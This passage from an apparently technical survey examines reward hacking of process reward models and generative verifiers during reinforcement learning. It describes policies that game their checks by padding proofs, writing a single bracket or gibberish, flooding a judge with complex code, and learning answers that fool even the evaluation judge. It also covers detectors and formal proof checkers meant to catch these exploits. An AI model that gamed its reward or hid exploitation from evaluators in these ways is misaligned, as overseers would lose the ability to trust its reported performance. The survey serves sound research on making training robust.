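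The source of the labels limits what updating the reward model can fix. Checking final answers catches padding that leads to a wrong answer, but not bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Open-ended proofs and similar tasks have no final answer to check, so DeepSeek had to use repeated checks by its own verifier.

The PRM must also be retrained often. In Cheng and colleagues' run, the policy collapsed within about five updates, so retraining the PRM every hundred steps would have been too late. In a controlled experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted a flaw in an answer checker and switched to a reliable checker at intervals. Using the reliable checker every 10 steps delayed the damage in milder cases, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the text that triggered the flaw.

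More generally, the policy may adapt to each improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that repairing an evaluator can redirect or hide the exploitation instead of ending it. It is therefore safer to repeat an independent check throughout training than to rely on the updated PRM's scores to show that the exploit has gone.

### Combining models and detecting exploits

If a PRM's mistakes are hard to remove, another option is to try to detect traces that exploit them. *EST-PRM* tests three detectors on Math-Shepherd's PRM, using traces with inserted or reordered steps. The table shows how many edited traces each detector caught. Each wrongly flagged between 1% and 6% of ordinary traces.

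| Detector | Inserted steps | Reordered steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with a language-model critic | 19% | 34% | 0.72 |
| Length penalty | 13% | 22% | 0.63 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 0% | 0.53 |

The ensemble takes the lower of the PRM's score and the critic's score. It flags a trace if this lower score is well above the PRM's score for the same trace before editing. A policy's answers have no earlier version to compare with, so this detector can't be used in training as it stands.

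Its rule also works against its purpose, because the detector flags only traces that the critic approves. The critic gives a score of 0 or 1, and when it gives 0, the lower score is 0 and the detector doesn't flag the trace. The lower score can also never exceed the PRM's own, so the detector can flag a trace only if the edit raised the PRM's score. With the study's usual threshold of 10%, edits did so in 22.4% of the traces with inserted steps and 32.8% of the reordered ones, so the ensemble caught about as many as it could.

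The lower of the PRM and critic scores might work better as a reward, because a wrong trace that the critic rejects would then earn 0 however well the PRM scored it. *EST-PRM* does not test this.

#### Why conformal abstention caught nothing

Conformal prediction sets thresholds that have a known error rate on ordinary data. *EST-PRM* applies it to the negative of each PRM score, $-S$. The detector finds the 95th percentile of $-S$ on 1,000 ordinary traces and flags any trace with a higher value.

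Because of the minus sign, the detector flags traces with unusually *low* scores. If 5% of ordinary traces score below 0.2, it flags only traces below 0.2, so an exploit that raises a bad trace's score from 0.5 to 0.8 can't trigger it.

The paper gives a different explanation, which is that the edits move scores within the normal range but not above it. That would be a problem even with the sign reversed. Many ordinary traces already score near the top of the scale, so a high score alone can't distinguish a good solution from an exploit.

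#### The length penalty

The third detector subtracts 0.02 from the trace score for each step, then flags a trace if the result rises by more than a set amount. This makes padding harder to detect. In the running example, three extra steps raise the mean from 0.667 to 0.783, an increase of 17.5%. After the penalty, the scores are 0.607 and 0.663, an increase of 9.3%, which is below a 10% threshold.

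The same penalty would be more useful as a reward, since it halves the gain from padding in this example. A formula that helps detect an exploit can hinder efforts to remove the incentive for it, and vice versa.

#### Detectors that know what to look for

Examples of an exploit make better detection possible. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained policy's answers with those of the original model to infer what training had rewarded. It then split this reward into features and looked for those that contributed unusually much to a small set of known exploits. The resulting detectors reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple thresholds on the reward. But the study covered outcome rewards, and the method needs a trained policy and examples of exploits, so it is better suited to investigating a finished run than to giving warnings during training.

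#### Whether more judges help

Combining several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. All the padding exploits that Shihab and Afrin found against Qwen's PRM also raised the score from RLHFlow's PRM, so averaging the two would not have stopped them. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Disagreement between reward models can still be informative, but only for unusual text. Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and an answer's true quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for adversarial ones. Penalising disagreement from the start of training would therefore mostly add noise, and it makes more sense to flag disagreement when it becomes unusually high.

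A PRM and an answer checker make more clearly different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which using a PRM as the main reward led to exploitation, but using it only when every sampled answer was wrong did not. A correctness reward gives GRPO no training signal in those cases, so the PRM is used only on the problems where it can help most.

### Verifiers that write a critique

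A *generative verifier*, like the PRM that Rahman and colleagues used, writes an explanation before its verdict. This might help it detect errors that a quick judgement would miss, and their policy improved once they added format rules.

Reinforcement learning has also exposed weaknesses in generative verifiers that a fixed test missed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested verifiers that compare a mathematical answer with a known one. A 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier did well on a fixed test after fine-tuning, but about 450 steps into reinforcement learning, its rewards diverged sharply from those of a stronger judge. The policy had learned to exploit the verifier by writing a single character, such as an opening bracket, or long stretches of gibberish. The policy's accuracy then collapsed, which did not happen with a rule-based checker or with the same verifier without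 fine-tuning.

In the fixed tests in *Checking the Checkers*, simple patterns like these fooled generative verifiers up to 77.9% of the time, while verifiers that output a score directly resisted them. Writing an explanation therefore doesn't make a verifier robust, and may give it more opportunities to generate reasons to accept a wrong answer.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that five training runs against a generative verifier all collapsed because, when a response contained no answer, the verifier supplied one in its own explanation and then approved it. Qwen's PRM similarly gave perfect scores to empty promises, though for a different reason.

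Both kinds of verifier might benefit from training on unfinished answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that was trained on unfinished answers labelled incorrect and then accepted generic openings only 0.1% of the time. Researchers have not yet tested this judge in reinforcement learning. A PRM would also need a signal that the answer has ended.

#### A right verdict for the wrong reason

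A verifier may write a critique without having understood the answer. Wang and colleagues checked critiques from models that had correctly chosen the better of two answers, and found flaws in 26% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. A model can pick the better answer by guessing, so a correct choice is weak evidence that its reasons are sound.

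The same researchers found that right answers to mathematical problems seldom came with invalid reasoning. But a generative PRM's verdict on a step is also a choice between two options, so training it only on whether the verdict is right could reward invalid reasoning. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses this directly by checking whether the errors a verifier reports exist.

#### Patches and harder-to-see exploits

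Some exploits have simple remedies. *Gaia2* (2026) trained an agent to use software tools, and the agent learned to overwhelm a language-model judge by filling its output with increasingly complex code. Adding a general style check to the verifier stopped this. The patch is worthwhile, but like Rahman and colleagues' format rules, it came after someone had seen the exploit.

More capable judges can also make exploitation harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size, and the stronger judge used for evaluation detected the exploitation. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled the evaluation judge too, so a designer relying on its scores alone would have concluded that training had succeeded.

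Most of this evidence concerns verifiers that judge final answers or compare whole responses. It shows that generative verifiers can fail badly when used in training, but it doesn't establish whether a generative PRM is more or less robust than an ordinary PRM of the same size trained on the same data.

### Formal proof checkers

Confident phrasing and formatting have no effect on a proof checker. In a language such as Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the checker rejects any translated step that contains a false deduction.

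A policy can still exploit rewards for valid proof steps. If the designer adds up the step rewards, the policy can pad its proofs with restatements and true lemmas that the proof never uses, since these are valid steps. Rewarding only a complete proof of the required statement avoids this problem but gives up step-by-step feedback.

The checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Suppose a problem concerns positive numbers, but a faulty translation requires a number to be both greater than and less than zero. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it is provable, and the checker will accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. The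 auditors proved 398 of these findings mechanically.

Translation errors matter most if the policy writes the formal statement itself, because it could then earn reward by choosing an easier one, much as Rahman and colleagues' policy appended a matrix problem that it could solve. Using a fixed statement that people have checked prevents this, but somebody has to write one for every problem. Translating individual steps of an informal solution is harder than translating the problem statement, because the translation has to capture both the step and what the solution has already established.

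Automatic translation can nevertheless be accurate enough to help in training. One system in *Checking the Checkers* translates a policy's most common answer to a question into Lean and tries to prove it. Of the answers the system accepted, 84.5% were correct. Training one model with this check gave an average accuracy of 35.40% over nine benchmarks, almost the same as training with known answers (35.56%). However, a policy that learned which statements the system mistranslates could increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong.
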